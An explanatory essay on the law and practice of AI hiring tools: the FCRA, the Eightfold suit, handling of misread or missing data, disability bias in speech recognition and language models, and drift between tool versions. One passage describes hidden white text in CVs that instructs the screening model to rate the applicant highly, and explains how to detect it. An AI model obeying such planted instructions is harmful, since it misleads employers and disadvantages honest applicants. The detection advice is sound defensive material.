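The US Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 gives some applicants a chance to object before the employer rejects them. It covers "consumer reports", such as the background checks that companies compile and sell to employers. An employer that intends to reject someone because of such a report must first give them a copy and a summary of their rights. The applicant can then dispute an entry with the company that compiled the report. That company normally has 30 days to investigate, free of charge, and must correct or delete anything that is wrong or that it cannot verify. The act doesn't say how long the employer must wait after sending the copy, so a careful employer will hold the decision until the dispute ends.

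In *Kistler v. Eightfold AI*, a proposed class action filed in a California state court on 20 January 2026, job applicants Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik claim that scores from screening tools are consumer reports too. According to Mondaq's *AI Hiring Under Fire* (2026), they allege that Eightfold, whose customers include Microsoft and PayPal, compiled data about applicants, scored them from zero to five and filtered out low scorers before any person had considered them. They say that Eightfold never told them about the reports, gave them copies or let them dispute errors. They do not claim that the scores were biased. They are also suing under a similar California law, the Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act.

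Much may depend on where the data came from. National Law Review's *Groundbreaking Lawsuit Tests Whether AI Hiring Tools Trigger FCRA Compliance* (2026) lists the alleged sources, including LinkedIn profiles, location data and device tracking. A company that gathers such material and sells assessments based on it looks a lot like a background-checking agency. Eightfold denies the allegations. Its spokesperson told Reuters, as Jacobs reports, "We do not scrape social media and the like", and said its systems use only what candidates or employers provide.

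If that is true, Eightfold can argue that it only processes an employer's own files. The plaintiffs could still argue that the FCRA applies, because it covers companies that evaluate information about people for others as well as those that assemble it. In 2024 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, said that algorithmic hiring scores were likely to be consumer reports. It later withdrew that guidance, but a court could reach the same conclusion without it.

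No court appears to have published a ruling on the question yet, so the claim remains an allegation. According to National Law Review's *Scoring Applicants?* (2026), if the plaintiffs win, companies like Eightfold would need to let applicants see, dispute and correct information before a rejection. The FCRA allows damages of $100 to $1,000 for each wilful violation, so damages could total between $100,000 and $1 million for every thousand applicants in a class. An employer that buys a scoring tool should ask the vendor now which outside data go into the score. It would also lose little by showing applicants the information about them before it rejects them.

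### When the software cannot verify an input

Applicants can spot problems with their data, and sometimes the software can too. It may detect that it has nothing reliable to work from but produce a score anyway. Suppose Brackwater's tool gives 15 points for a customer-service certificate, and an applicant's upload fails. The tool gives her no points for the certificate, so she scores 51 instead of 66.

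"Unverified" means that nobody knows yet whether an applicant has a required certificate, while "absent" means that the applicant doesn't have it. A tool that gives zero for both treats a failed upload as evidence that the applicant lacks the certificate. If 80 of every 100 people whose uploads failed do hold the certificate, the zero is wrong for those 80.

Giving everyone the points would also be wrong, since people could then gain by leaving things out. Brackwater can have the tool calculate the score both with and without the missing item. This applicant gets 66 with the certificate and 51 without it, so the missing document decides whether she reaches the pass mark of 60, and her case should go to a person. Someone who would get 45 with the certificate and 30 without it fails either way, so nobody needs to ask for the document. If the software could not read the CV, the score could be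 anything from the lowest possible to the highest, so a person always has to review the application.

While a case is open, the rejection stays on hold. A recruiter can decide most cases, but a second person should agree before Brackwater rejects anyone for dishonesty.

| Problem | Signal | Evidence to collect | What closes the case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed extraction | Empty fields although the CV has text; years of work that don't add up | The original file beside the extracted fields | The recruiter enters the right values and runs the score again |
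| Missing field | A blank that could move the score across the pass mark | The missing item, from the applicant | The applicant replies, or a deadline passes after a reminder and the recruiter decides on the rest |
| Conflicting sources | The form, the CV or an online profile give different facts | The applicant's explanation and, if needed, a document | The recruiter records which source is right and why |
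| Suspected false identity | Names that don't match; one phone number on several applications | A live conversation and an identity check | The applicant passes the check, or two people agree on written evidence of deception |
| Hidden text aimed at the model | Extracted words that don't appear on the visible page | The visible page and the hidden words | The tool scores the visible text alone; two people decide whether any deception justifies rejection |
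| Suspected AI writing | No reliable signal of unfitness | Answers to questions about the work | The recruiter judges what the applicant can do |

Colorado's drafts dealt with missing information mainly after the rejection. The August draft required the employer to tell an applicant that incomplete information had led to the outcome and what else it needed, but the employer did not have to accept that information until the applicant asked for a human review. An email asking for a missing certificate before the rejection would save both of them these steps.

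### Suspected deception

Conflicting details often have innocent causes. An online profile may be out of date, a company may have changed its name after a takeover, or an applicant may have married since she got her degree. The software may also have matched her with someone else of the same name. An identity check before anyone starts work is still sensible. Colorado's act largely excludes software that detects fraud or verifies identity. According to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor, that exclusion applies only while the software is doing that job and not making a decision that the act covers. A vendor that lowers an applicant's hiring score because of a fraud flag could therefore lose the exclusion.

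An applicant can hide text in a CV, for example by putting white words on a white background that tell the model to rate the CV as an excellent match. A recruiter sees a blank space, but the model receives those words together with the employer's instructions and may follow them. The employer can detect hidden text by converting the page to an image, reading the text from the image and comparing it with the text in the file. The comparison will also pick up harmless leftovers from templates and the text layers in scanned documents. Whatever the cause, Brackwater should discard the first score, because nobody can tell how much the hidden text affected it. It should then score the visible text before deciding what to do about the hidden text.

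Using a language model to write a CV can distort the scores, though it isn't deception unless the employer has forbidden it. In *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, Xu, Li and Jiang (2025) found that models tended to prefer CVs they had written over versions written by people. In their simulations of hiring for 24 occupations, applicants who used the same model as the employer were 23% to 60% more likely to reach the shortlist than equally qualified people who wrote their own CVs. Laurito and colleagues (2025) found a similar preference in *AI–AI bias*, where models chose between descriptions of products, scientific papers and films. Both studies were experiments rather than records of real hiring, so the size of the effect at any particular employer is unknown. They still give Brackwater a reason to test its tool with human-written and model-written versions of the same CV, and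 to score extracted facts rather than prose where it can.

Another option is to reject whatever an AI detector flags, but early detectors were unreliable. *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (Liang et al., 2023) tested seven on 91 English-exam essays by non-native speakers, and on average they wrongly attributed about 61% of the essays to AI. Newer detectors can be much better. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) compared three commercial detectors with an open-source one, and the best made almost no errors on the paper's test texts.

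If 2,000 of Brackwater's 5,000 applicants wrote their own CVs, even a 1% false alarm rate would lead the detector to wrongly flag about 20 of them, who would have no easy way to prove that they did. A perfect detector could show that software had written the sentence "I handled complaints for four years", but Brackwater wants to know whether that is true of the applicant.

Suspicion alone is a poor reason to reject an applicant. An employer that receives hundreds of fake applications doesn't have to telephone everyone it suspects. It can first remove any hidden text and score the facts as each applicant states them. It can reject applicants who fall short even on their own account for that reason, and then call only the suspects who reach the pass mark.

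### A ten-year job that the software read as one year

Daniel, another of Brackwater's applicants, has spent ten years on an insurance company's helpline. His CV has two columns, like Ruth's, and the software attaches the dates of a one-year college course to the helpline job. It therefore records one year of experience, and his score falls from 71 to 52. The pass mark is 60, so without a review trigger he would get a rejection email.

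Brackwater has a trigger for work histories that leave more than five years unexplained. Daniel's leaves nine, so the software puts a hold on the rejection and sends his application to a recruiter, who handles it in four steps:

1. She opens the original CV beside the extracted fields and sees ten years in one and one year in the other. She doesn't ask Daniel for a payslip, because the CV is enough to show that the software copied it wrongly. Whether he really worked there for ten years is a separate question, which Brackwater answers by taking up references for everyone it hires.
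2. She enters the right dates and keeps a copy of the wrong ones, so that others can trace the fault later.
3. She runs the score again with the same software, settings and pass mark. It comes to 71. Because she changed only the dates, she knows that the misreading cost him 19 points.
4. She releases the hold and invites Daniel to the next stage. If the corrected score had been 58, she would have considered whether anything else in the application was wrong before letting the rejection go out.

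Daniel's case is now settled, but the fault may have affected other people. The recruiter reports it, and Brackwater holds every rejection of an applicant with a two-column CV while it investigates. Brackwater has to search by the cause of the error, because a search for applicants recorded as having one year of experience would find many who really have one year and would miss somebody whose eight years was recorded as three.

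Brackwater finds 400 two-column CVs among the 5,000. Checking them against the extracted fields takes a minute each, less than seven hours in total. The extracted dates are wrong for 90 CVs, including Ruth's, and the recruiters correct and rescore all 90. Ruth's missing years were too few to set off the trigger, and she had already received her rejection. Her score rises from 57 to 63.

Thirty-five people move from below the pass mark to 60 or above. Brackwater reopens their applications, apologises to those it had rejected and offers them interviews. Another 49 stay on the same side of the pass mark, so their results stand, although Brackwater should correct any explanation that cited the wrong dates. The other six drop below 60 because the software had credited them with too many years. Brackwater has already invited them to interview, and it would be fairer to keep those invitations, since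 the mistake was Brackwater's and the interviewers can judge for themselves.

The same fault may have caused rejections in earlier campaigns. If a software update introduced it, Brackwater can search from the date of the update. Otherwise it has to go back as far as it still has the CVs. Most of those posts will no longer be open, but Brackwater can still tell the people affected and offer them an interview the next time it recruits.

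## Disability, accommodation and tests that misread people

Ruth's corrected score of 63 still includes a deduction for the year she was ill. She passes anyway, but someone with the same gap and a slightly weaker CV would lose the chance of a job because of illness.

Automated tests can make the same kind of mistake. A timed game may score fast clicking as "decision speed" and give a low mark to an applicant with arthritis in her hands. Software that analyses video may treat a face that moves little after a stroke as a lack of enthusiasm. HireVue, a large seller of video interviews, said in 2021 that it had stopped analysing faces. In a voice interview, one program turns the answers into text and another scores the text, so an applicant loses marks for things she never said if the first program transcribes her wrongly.

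Career gaps are the easiest of these problems to fix, because the employer can leave them out of the score. If recent practice matters for the job, the employer can test it directly. Speech is harder to deal with, because a voice interview needs some way of recognising the words.

### How often speech recognition gets the words wrong

Researchers measure speech recognition by its word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and invented words divided by the number of words spoken. At 50%, the software makes about one mistake for every two words spoken.

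Zhao, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Quantification of Automatic Speech Recognition System Performance*, tested services from Amazon, Microsoft, Google and OpenAI on 850 recordings of deaf, hard-of-hearing and hearing people. Alsayegh and Masood (2025), in *Benchmarking Commercial Speech Recognition and Multimodal Large Language Models on Dysarthric Speech*, tested eight commercial services on eight people with dysarthria, a disorder that weakens control of the speech muscles. Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?*, compared nine downloadable models, including OpenAI's Whisper and Alibaba's Qwen3-ASR, on about 43,000 recordings. For stuttering, *Comparison of performance of automatic recognizers for stutters in speech* gives a figure only for Whisper.

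| Speakers | Word error rate | Comparison | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 deaf or hard-of-hearing people | 52.6%, the average of four services | 5.0% for 9 hearing people | Zhao and colleagues |
| 4 people with severe dysarthria | 51.8% to 68.8%, depending on the service | 0.9% to 7.6% for 2 people with mild dysarthria | Alsayegh and Masood |
| People who stutter | 24.65% (Whisper) | 12.8% on general speech, from a separate test | *Comparison of performance of automatic recognizers for stutters in speech* |
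| People with Indian accents | 19.0% (Whisper large-v3); 7.8% (Qwen3-ASR-1.7B) | US accents: 7.5%; 5.8% | Ginjala and colleagues |
| Black Americans | 10.2% (Whisper large-v3); 8.5% (Qwen3-ASR-1.7B) | White Americans: 9.4%; 2.8% | Ginjala and colleagues |

The recordings differ from row to row, so only comparisons within a row mean much, and some of the groups are tiny. Ginjala and colleagues used people reading sentences aloud, which is easier to transcribe than an interview answer. *RW-Voice-EQ Bench* (2026), a test of voice systems under realistic conditions, reports that the systems that do best on read speech are often not the best at transcribing natural conversation. A vendor's accuracy figure from clean recordings is little guide to how its tool will perform with a nervous applicant in a noisy kitchen.

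A bigger model isn't always safer. Whisper large-v3 had a higher error rate on Indian accents than the much smaller Whisper model (17.6%) because it invented words. For example, it transcribed "grow sea monkeys" as "go and see what happens". A recruiter who reads only the transcript has no reason to doubt such a fluent sentence. Pauses can also increase errors, and people pause to think in interviews. When Ginjala and colleagues added some silence to the recordings, the small Whisper model's error rate for African accents rose more than fourfold.

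How much speech recognition error rates vary within each group matters as much as the average. Zhao and colleagues found an error rate of 9.5% for deaf and hard-of-hearing people with highly intelligible speech and 85.9% for those with the least intelligible speech. *Deaf and Hard of Hearing Access to Intelligent Personal Assistants* (2026) reports that Amazon's Alexa made no errors for half of the deaf and hard-of-hearing participants but understood nothing that two of them said. An employer therefore can't tell whether its software will recognize an applicant's speech just from knowing that she is deaf.

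Training speech recognition software on a person's own voice reduces its errors. *EvolveCaptions* (Wu and Jain, 2025) cut the error rate for deaf and hard-of-hearing speakers from 53% to 27% over four rounds of recording and retraining. That still leaves about one mistake in every four words, and repeated recording is a lot to ask of a job applicant.

### Disability cues in CVs and application forms

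Language models can also mark people down for a disability they mention in writing. Kamruzzaman and Kim (2025), in *The Impact of Disability Disclosure on Fairness and Bias*, asked five models to choose among three candidates for jobs in 16 occupations. The candidates had the same name, gender and race, and the prompt described their qualifications as alike. They differed only in their answer to a question about disability, which was "yes", "no" or "I do not want to answer".

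Across 102,000 samples, all five models most often chose the person who answered "no". GPT-4o mini chose applicants who refused to answer even less often than those who said "yes". One model's stated reason for its choice was that the candidate had built a career without needing accommodations and so might be more adaptable.

A forced choice between otherwise identical people will magnify a slight preference, because the model has no other difference to base its choice on. A tool that scores one full application at a time might penalise disability much less. The models were also mostly small, and newer ones have replaced them.

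Glazko and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying and Improving Disability Bias in GPT-Based Resume Screening*, ran a test closer to real screening. They had GPT-4 compare a CV with the same CV plus a disability-related award, scholarship, panel talk and membership. GPT-4 ranked the longer CV first in only about a quarter of 60 comparisons, though the extra achievements should have helped. Phutane, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *ABLEIST*, gave six models 2,820 hiring scenarios and looked for stereotypes in the responses. Harmful content such as tokenism (valuing a disabled person as a symbol) rose sharply when the candidate's gender or caste was also marginalised.

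An employer can keep the answer to a disability question away from the model, since the answer is collected for monitoring and isn't needed for scoring. It can't remove every clue to disability from a CV, but it can repeat the paired-CV experiment on its own tool. The experiment doesn't require any disabled applicants, which is useful because their numbers are small and selection-rate statistics therefore seldom capture disability.

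### US law after the EEOC removed its guidance

The Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA) of 1990 covers employers with at least 15 employees. They must make reasonable accommodations, meaning changes that let a disabled person compete fairly, unless a change would cause undue hardship. They may not use a test that screens out a disabled person unless it is job-related and consistent with business necessity. A claim can rest on one person being screened out, without evidence of a gap between groups. The test must also measure the applicant's skills rather than the impairment, unless the employer means to test the impaired skill.

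That exception matters to Brackwater, whose staff talk to customers on the phone. Brackwater may test whether customers can understand an applicant, but it can't assume that speech recognition software accurately recognizes the speech of the same people customers understand.

In May 2022 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces the rules against disability discrimination in employment, published *The Americans with Disabilities Act and the Use of Software*, which explains how those rules apply to hiring software. In one example, a chatbot rejects people with long gaps in their work history, which may unlawfully screen out someone whose gap was due to a disability. The agency also warned that an employer is usually responsible for a test even if a vendor designed it. The Justice Department published guidance at the same time, telling employers to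 consider how a tool could affect people with different disabilities.

The EEOC took its AI hiring guidance off its website in January 2025, and it was still missing when National Law Review checked in March 2026 for *The Federal Government Quietly Removed Its AI Hiring Guidance* (2026). The guidance was never binding and the ADA has not changed, so employers' legal duties are the same. Employers have lost an official explanation of those duties, although the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, a civil rights organisation, hosts a copy. The agency also looks less likely to enforce them, because its chair did not include AI in her stated priorities.

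California's Civil Rights Council announced in *Civil Rights Council Secures Approval for Regulations to Protect Against Employment Discrimination* (2025) that new rules on automated hiring would apply from 1 October 2025. The rules are separate from the state's privacy regulations and are not limited to large businesses. Under them, a test, question or puzzle game that elicits information about a disability may be an unlawful medical inquiry. Employers must also keep the data from automated decisions for at least four years.

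*California Approves Landmark AI Employment Regulations* (Waddell, Rosenquist and colleagues, 2025) compares the final rules with earlier drafts. An employer may have to offer an accommodation when a tool measures reaction time or dexterity, or analyses tone of voice or facial expression. A draft had treated personality questions in general as medical tests, but the final version prohibits them only if they are likely to elicit information about a disability. This is easier on employers, but they still have to work out which questions are prohibited. Asking how often someone feels too tired to see friends, for example, is probably prohibited.

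### The complaint against Intuit and HireVue

HR Dive reported that the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) of Colorado filed a complaint with the state's Civil Rights Division and the EEOC on 19 March 2025. It concerns D.K., a Deaf Pawnee woman who had worked for the software company Intuit during tax seasons since 2019. The ACLU's *Complaint of Discrimination* (2025) gives her account, which no court has tested.

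D.K. had been leading a team of about 400 tax associates and had earned a bonus every year. Her manager encouraged her to apply for promotion to seasonal manager. In June 2024 Intuit emailed her an invitation to a video interview on HireVue's platform. The invitation gave an address for technical support but didn't mention accommodations. D.K. knew whom to ask because she already worked there, and she requested captions typed by a trained person. Intuit told her the platform had subtitles she could turn on, but she found no such option when she started the interview. She relied on her browser's automatic captions, which made mistakes with complicated words.

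Intuit rejected a deaf applicant in August. In September she received feedback advising her to give more concise answers and "practice active listening". The complaint alleges that the interview measured her deafness, and claims discrimination based on disability and race.

Both companies denied the allegations. HireVue's chief executive said Intuit had not used an AI-based assessment in the interview, and Intuit said it provides reasonable accommodations to all applicants. HireVue's denial concerns the weakest part of the complaint. The ACLU describes what the platform can do with speech, but it infers from the feedback email's generic wording and return address that software scored D.K. Intuit's settings for that interview would show whether it did. The claim about captions doesn't depend on this, because D.K. needed to understand the questions whether software or a person judged her replies.

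The complaint also describes an earlier episode in which Intuit used software to check how closely staff followed a script on customer calls. D.K. and her manager concluded that it was misrecognizing her speech. Customers rated her highly, but Intuit allegedly said it could not fix the measurement and moved her from phone calls to written chat.

No agency finding, ruling or settlement appears to be public.

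### Triggers, holds and other ways to test the same skill

A request for an accommodation should go to a person whenever it arrives, and so should any case with certain signs that the applicant may need one. A request counts even if the applicant doesn't use the word "accommodation" or cite a law.

| Trigger | Hold | Alternative assessment | Who may see medical information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request before the test | Stop the deadline and keep a place open at the next stage | The same test with captions, extra time or screen-reader support; failing that, a work sample or a conversation with a person | The accommodation contact; the assessor learns only the format |
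| Request during the test | Stop the clock, save the answers and don't score them | Finish in the new format, with fresh questions to replace any that the barrier affected | The accommodation contact; the test platform's support staff learn only what to change |
| Request after the test | Hold the rejection, or reopen the application if the email has gone out | New questions in a format that works; the first score no longer counts | The accommodation contact; the new assessor sees neither the reason nor the first score |
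| A disclosed condition that bears on the format, such as a stammer before a voice interview | Wait to score the test until the applicant has replied to an offer, or a deadline has passed after a reminder | Whichever option the applicant chooses, including the ordinary test | The recruiter who reads the disclosure passes it to the accommodation contact and keeps it out of the scoring data |
| A technical failure linked to assistive technology, such as a button that a screen reader can't find | Don't record a zero or a withdrawal | Repeat the test once it works, or have a person ask the questions | Technicians see the fault and the equipment, not the diagnosis |

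The accommodation contact is someone in human resources who takes no part in the hiring decision. The ADA requires employers to keep medical information confidential and in separate files, though they may tell a manager about an accommodation that the manager has to provide. An employer may ask for evidence if neither the disability nor the need is obvious, but demanding a doctor's letter before turning on captions serves little purpose. British employers, too, must make reasonable adjustments for disabled applicants, and the law limits the health questions they may ask before a job offer.

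A good alternative tests the same skill in a different way. If Brackwater wants to know how an applicant would calm an angry caller, she can write her reply, or a person can listen to it. A general interview about her career would also be accessible, but it wouldn't test that skill, and she might pass or fail for unrelated reasons. Whoever assesses her should use the same criteria as for everyone else.

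### Why extra points are a poor remedy

Adding the same bonus to every deaf applicant's score, say 10 points, would be cheaper, but it wouldn't correct the scores reliably because the software mishears some applicants much more than others. Suppose three deaf applicants give answers worth 75 in a voice interview with a pass mark of 60. The software hears the first almost perfectly and gives her 73, mishears some of the second's answers and gives him 55, and mishears nearly all of the third's and gives her 20. With the bonus they get 83, 65 and 30. The first would have passed anyway, and the third still fails although her answers were as good as the others'. A fourth deaf applicant, whom the software hears perfectly and whose answers are worth 52, passes with 62. A bonus of 40 would let the third applicant pass, but almost anyone else who received it would pass too, whatever they said.

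An American employer that added points for accents would also run into a federal ban, in force since 1991, on adjusting test scores by race or national origin. Extra points for a disability reach only the people who tell the employer about it.

Many people don't ask for an accommodation, often because they don't know they should. Someone with a tremor may not realise that a puzzle game records how steadily she moves the mouse, and the employer may not know either. The California Civil Rights Council's *Proposed Modifications to Employment Regulations Regarding Automated-Decision Systems* noted, in its reasons for an early draft of the rules, that vendors often treat such details as trade secrets. Those who do know may worry that asking will count against them. D.K. feared that asking to skip the video interview would hurt her chances, so she didn't ask.

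Brackwater could deal with much of this in the invitation by stating what the test measures, how long each answer may take and whether software transcribes speech, then listing the alternatives and a contact person. HR Dive reported that the EEOC gave similar advice when it updated its guidance on visual disabilities. If applicants can choose captions or written questions from a menu, most never need to mention a disability.

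### Captions after a failed interview

Suppose Brackwater gives the 1,200 applicants who reach its pass mark an interview in which a recorded voice asks five questions and software transcribes and scores the answers. Helen, who is hard of hearing, scores 41 when she needs 60, and gets a rejection email on Monday. On Wednesday she replies that she couldn't make out some of the questions and asks for captions.

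Brackwater might argue that it can't accommodate a need it didn't know about. That would be a weak argument here, because the invitation never said that the questions would be spoken without captions. It treats her email as a trigger:

1. The recruiter who opens it reopens the application the same day, tells Helen so and keeps an interview place free for her. He then forwards the email to the accommodation contact.
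2. The contact asks Helen what would let her do her best, without asking for a diagnosis. Helen wants captions. She also mentions that phone menus often fail to recognise her voice.
3. The contact listens to the recording. Brackwater had asked about a customer who was "charged twice", and Helen had heard "changed twice" and described a customer who kept altering an order. Of the 600 words she spoke, the software also got 180 wrong, an error rate of 30%. Captions would solve the first problem but not the second.
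4. Brackwater offers her five new questions with captions, and a recruiter who hasn't seen the 41 listens to her answers and marks them against the usual criteria. She gets 68 and goes through. Had she got 50, the rejection would have stood, this time on the strength of what she had said.

Helen's file records that she had captioned questions and that a person marked her answers. Her emails about her hearing stay with the contact.

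The captions were missing for all 1,200 people. Brackwater could search for the two-column CVs its software misread, but it has no list of applicants who are hard of hearing and shouldn't try to compile one. It therefore writes to all 500 people who failed the interview, tells them that captions and a human listener are now available, and invites anyone who had trouble with the format to try again. If 40 people accept and each new interview takes 20 minutes to mark, the marking will take about 13 hours. Captioning the five questions before the campaign opened would have taken less than an hour, although it would not have helped the people whose answers the software misheard.

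## Unapproved versions, changed settings and drift

A hiring tool can change between one scoring and the next. The supplier may have replaced the language model overnight, or a colleague may have reworded the job criteria that morning, and the same CV would then get a different score for reasons unrelated to the applicant. When a recruiter corrected Daniel's dates and ran his score again, she assumed that nothing else about the tool had changed.

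### What makes up a version

The approved version is the exact combination of parts that Brackwater tested and signed off. Changing any part creates an untested version.

| Part | A change that is easy to miss | Who makes it |
|---|---|---|
| Extraction software | An update reads two-column CVs straight across the page | Supplier |
| Language model | The supplier moves to a newer model, or the model's maker retires the old one | Supplier or model company |
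| Prompt (the instructions that go to the model with each CV) | A new sentence tells the model to favour recent experience | Supplier or the employer's administrator |
| Job criteria and weights | "Customer service experience" becomes "call-centre experience" | Recruiter |
| Settings | The model marks all the criteria in one request instead of one at a time | Supplier |
| Pass mark | It rises from 60 to 65 because the interview diary is full | Hiring manager |

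None of these changes produces an error message. The last one doesn't change any scores, but with it, Ruth's corrected score of 63 would lead to a rejection instead of an interview.

Model companies often provide an address that always leads to their newest model. A supplier that uses it can change versions without deciding to. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), a comparison of programs that grade written answers, used an address called "jev-latest" and didn't log which version replied during its main runs. In a separate check on the same day, one version answered all 2,250 requests. A recruitment campaign lasts for weeks, so Brackwater would learn little about the rest of it from a one-day check.

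A supplier can also lose access to a model. During the essay-grading study in *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), a provider restricted access to one version and the researchers could no longer use it. A supplier in that position has to move its customers to another model, whether or not they have tested it.

Some scoring happens outside the approved tool. Barnes & Thornburg warns that recruiters may use public AI platforms on their own initiative. If a recruiter pastes CVs into a chatbot, the employer has no record of which version scored them, or even of the scores.

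### The same application, scored twice

An unchanged version can still give the same application two different scores. Language models usually pick each word partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. Lowering it reduces the variation but doesn't always remove it.

Most recent tests used essays, short answers or comments instead of CVs, so they are a better guide to the kind of variation an employer should expect than to its size. In *Reliability, validity, and diagnostic evidence for multi-model LLM short-answer scoring* (2026), three models each marked 996 short answers three times on a scale from 0 to 4. The models were very consistent about which answers were better but less consistent about the marks. GPT's runs agreed exactly on only 36% of the answers, against 72% for DeepSeek, and GPT's marks differed by 0.24 points on average between runs.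 The same proportion of Brackwater's 100-point scale would be about six points, which is the difference between Ruth's 57 and her corrected 63.

Average grades can hide changes in individual ones. In *ListQA* (2026), a model graded answers from three other models five times, with 9,045 answers in each set. The average grade for a set moved by at most 0.0017 on a scale from 0 to 1, but 10% to 14% of individual answers did not get the same grade every time. A supplier could truthfully call such a tool stable based on its average grades.

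Other results are more reassuring. In *LLM Predictive Scoring and Validation* (2026), a model read 11,020 comments by fans and predicted the rating each fan had given. It made the same prediction in all three runs for 81% of the comments, and its predictions for nearly all the rest varied by one point. In hiring, a one-point change would affect the outcome only for applicants right beside the pass mark.

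In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, the grading program Jev, which estimates the probability that an answer meets a criterion, changed its verdict on about 3% of chemistry answers over five runs. Its average probability for each of those answers was within 0.1 of the 0.5 cut-off. Brackwater can therefore score most applications once and rescore only those near the pass mark of 60. If the repeated scores fall on both sides of the pass mark, the application should go to a person.

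Brackwater could average the repeated scores instead, but *LLM Judges as Raters* warns that averaging makes a score steadier without making it more accurate. A model that scores career changers ten points too low will still do so after averaging. Recruiters also need a rule against rerunning a favourite candidate until she passes, and the log should keep every run to help enforce it.

If scores can vary by six points, Daniel's recruiter could tell him that correcting the misread dates accounted for most of the 19 points he gained, but she couldn't be sure it accounted for all of them.

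### What an upgrade or a new prompt does to scores

Changing the model can move scores much further than rerunning the same one. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, an upgrade within the same family of models shifted essay marks by up to 13% of the scale. Two models whose marks tracked human marks equally well gave the same essays marks that differed by up to 219 points out of 1,000. A pass mark chosen for the lenient model would have failed many people under the harsh one.

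Rewording the instructions also changed the order of the models from harshest to most lenient for English essays, but not for Portuguese ones. The researchers tested models on only one hosting platform, where an upgrade could change the surrounding software along with the model, so they couldn't tell which of the two caused a difference. An employer that buys a finished product can't tell either.

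The test closest to hiring is *Using Large Language Models to Support High Volume Application Review* (2026). GPT-4o, GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.2 each scored 1,200 personal statements from applicants to an undergraduate research programme. The models mostly agreed about strong statements. For applicants with totals below 10, the highest and lowest of the three scores differed by at least four points on average. If screening tools behave the same way, a change of version will mostly affect low scorers, whose applications recruiters read least.

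GPT-5.2 also followed the scoring guide much more closely than GPT-4o, particularly for weak statements. An upgrade may well be an improvement, and an employer that refused every update would keep the older model's mistakes.

### Catching a change before the rejections go out

Brackwater can catch most unapproved changes with five steps, in this order:

1. **Record a version identifier with each decision.** It should name the exact release of the model and the extraction software, the settings and the pass mark. It should also include a fingerprint of the prompt and job criteria, which is a short code that software calculates from the text and that changes if someone alters even a comma.
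2. **Compare it with the approved list.** Software can do this for every application before any message goes out.
3. **Hold rejections on a mismatch.** Invitations can still go out, because an interviewer will meet those applicants anyway.
4. **Rescore a fixed set of test applications.** Brackwater already knows how the approved version scored them.
5. **Approve the new version or roll back to the old one.** A named person signs the decision and records the reasons.

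Suppose Brackwater's test set is 100 old applications, many with scores between 50 and 70, and includes two-column CVs and career gaps. Before approving the current version, Brackwater scored the set five times, and no more than four applications crossed the pass mark between any two runs. The new version moves 11 across, nine of them downwards. This is unlikely to be chance, so recruiters read the 11 applications. If the new results are better, Brackwater can approve the new version, perhaps with a different pass mark. If they are worse, it goes back to the current one.

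A smaller set can also work. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, rescoring 20 essays caught four of the five shifts that the researchers had identified. But an employer that tests only after an identifier mismatch will miss changes that don't affect the identifier, such as new hosting software under the same model name. Brackwater should therefore run its set at the start of each campaign and every week until the campaign closes.

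Rolling back is possible only while the old model exists, so Brackwater can ask for a contract that keeps each version available until the campaign ends. If it has to change versions halfway, it should rescore everyone with the new one before ranking them, since applicants who score 64 under different versions may be quite different.

### What suppliers must disclose

Colorado's act will also require suppliers to tell employers about material updates. In the text of 6 May, eight days before the governor signed the bill, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) includes patches, new versions and changes to model parameters or default settings, if the supplier knows or should know that they are likely to materially affect the tool's outputs or stated purpose. Routine maintenance and bug fixes don't count unless they have such an effect.

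The enacted law kept the duty. Mayer Brown (2026) lists it along with notice of "intentional and substantial modifications", which are deliberate changes that materially alter what the tool is for. Suppliers must also report changes to the tool's limitations and to the measures that reduce its risks. Baker Botts' *Colorado Repeals and Replaces AI Act* adds that public release notes are enough if the supplier tells each employer directly about their release.

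This gives Brackwater limited help, because the supplier has a "reasonable" time to give notice and nothing in the text requires it to do so before the update. The supplier also decides which changes are material. It might think an update that takes one point off every score is trivial, but if 100 of Brackwater's applicants would otherwise have scored exactly 60, they would all now fail.

The company that makes the underlying language model may owe no notice, since the duty covers only technology that its developer marketed, configured or sold for important decisions such as hiring. The Colorado Department of Law's August draft partly addressed this by requiring a company that builds a product on someone else's model to obtain the available documentation and pass it on. According to Mondaq, the October draft kept a similar duty and clarified that an employer does not become a developer merely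 by configuring a tool as the supplier instructs.

Rejected applicants in Colorado can ask for the tool's version number, if it has one and the supplier has disclosed it. Suppliers must keep version identifiers and changelogs for three years. Employers must keep compliance records for the same period, and under the bill these "may include" version identifiers. That leaves employers some choice, but one that recorded the version only as "latest" would have trouble answering the applicant.

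The EU's AI Act mainly addresses whether a changed system still meets the legal requirements. Before a high-risk system goes on sale, it must pass a check called a conformity assessment. Under Article 3, a later change is a substantial modification if the supplier did not plan for it in that assessment and it affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. The supplier must then repeat the assessment. Planned changes are not substantial modifications, and the supplier's instructions must describe them, so Brackwater can learn of future updates from the instructions.

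An employer that substantially modifies a hiring system takes on the supplier's duties under Article 25 of the EU AI Act. Moving the pass mark with a control that the supplier provided is unlikely to count as a substantial modification, but rewriting a CV tool's prompt so that it also judges personality might. Article 25 also covers giving a general-purpose system a high-risk purpose, so an employer could take on the same duties if its recruiter sets up a public chatbot to reject applicants. These duties start on 2 December 2027. Article 111 largely exempts recruitment systems already on the market by then, unless a later update significantly changes their design.

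Neither law entitles an employer to advance notice of every change that could alter a rejection. Brackwater's contract should therefore require, say, 30 days' notice of any change to the model, prompt or extraction software, and a version identifier with each score.

### Drift and the population stability index

A tool can become unreliable even if nobody changes it. For example, Brackwater might advertise on a new website that attracts school leavers, or applicants might start using chatbots to write their CVs. This is drift, a change over time in a tool's inputs or outputs that makes earlier testing a poor guide to how it performs now.

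Lenders have long watched for the same thing in credit scores, often with the population stability index. An employer sorts scores into bands and compares each band's share of applicants now with its share when the employer approved the tool. For each band it calculates

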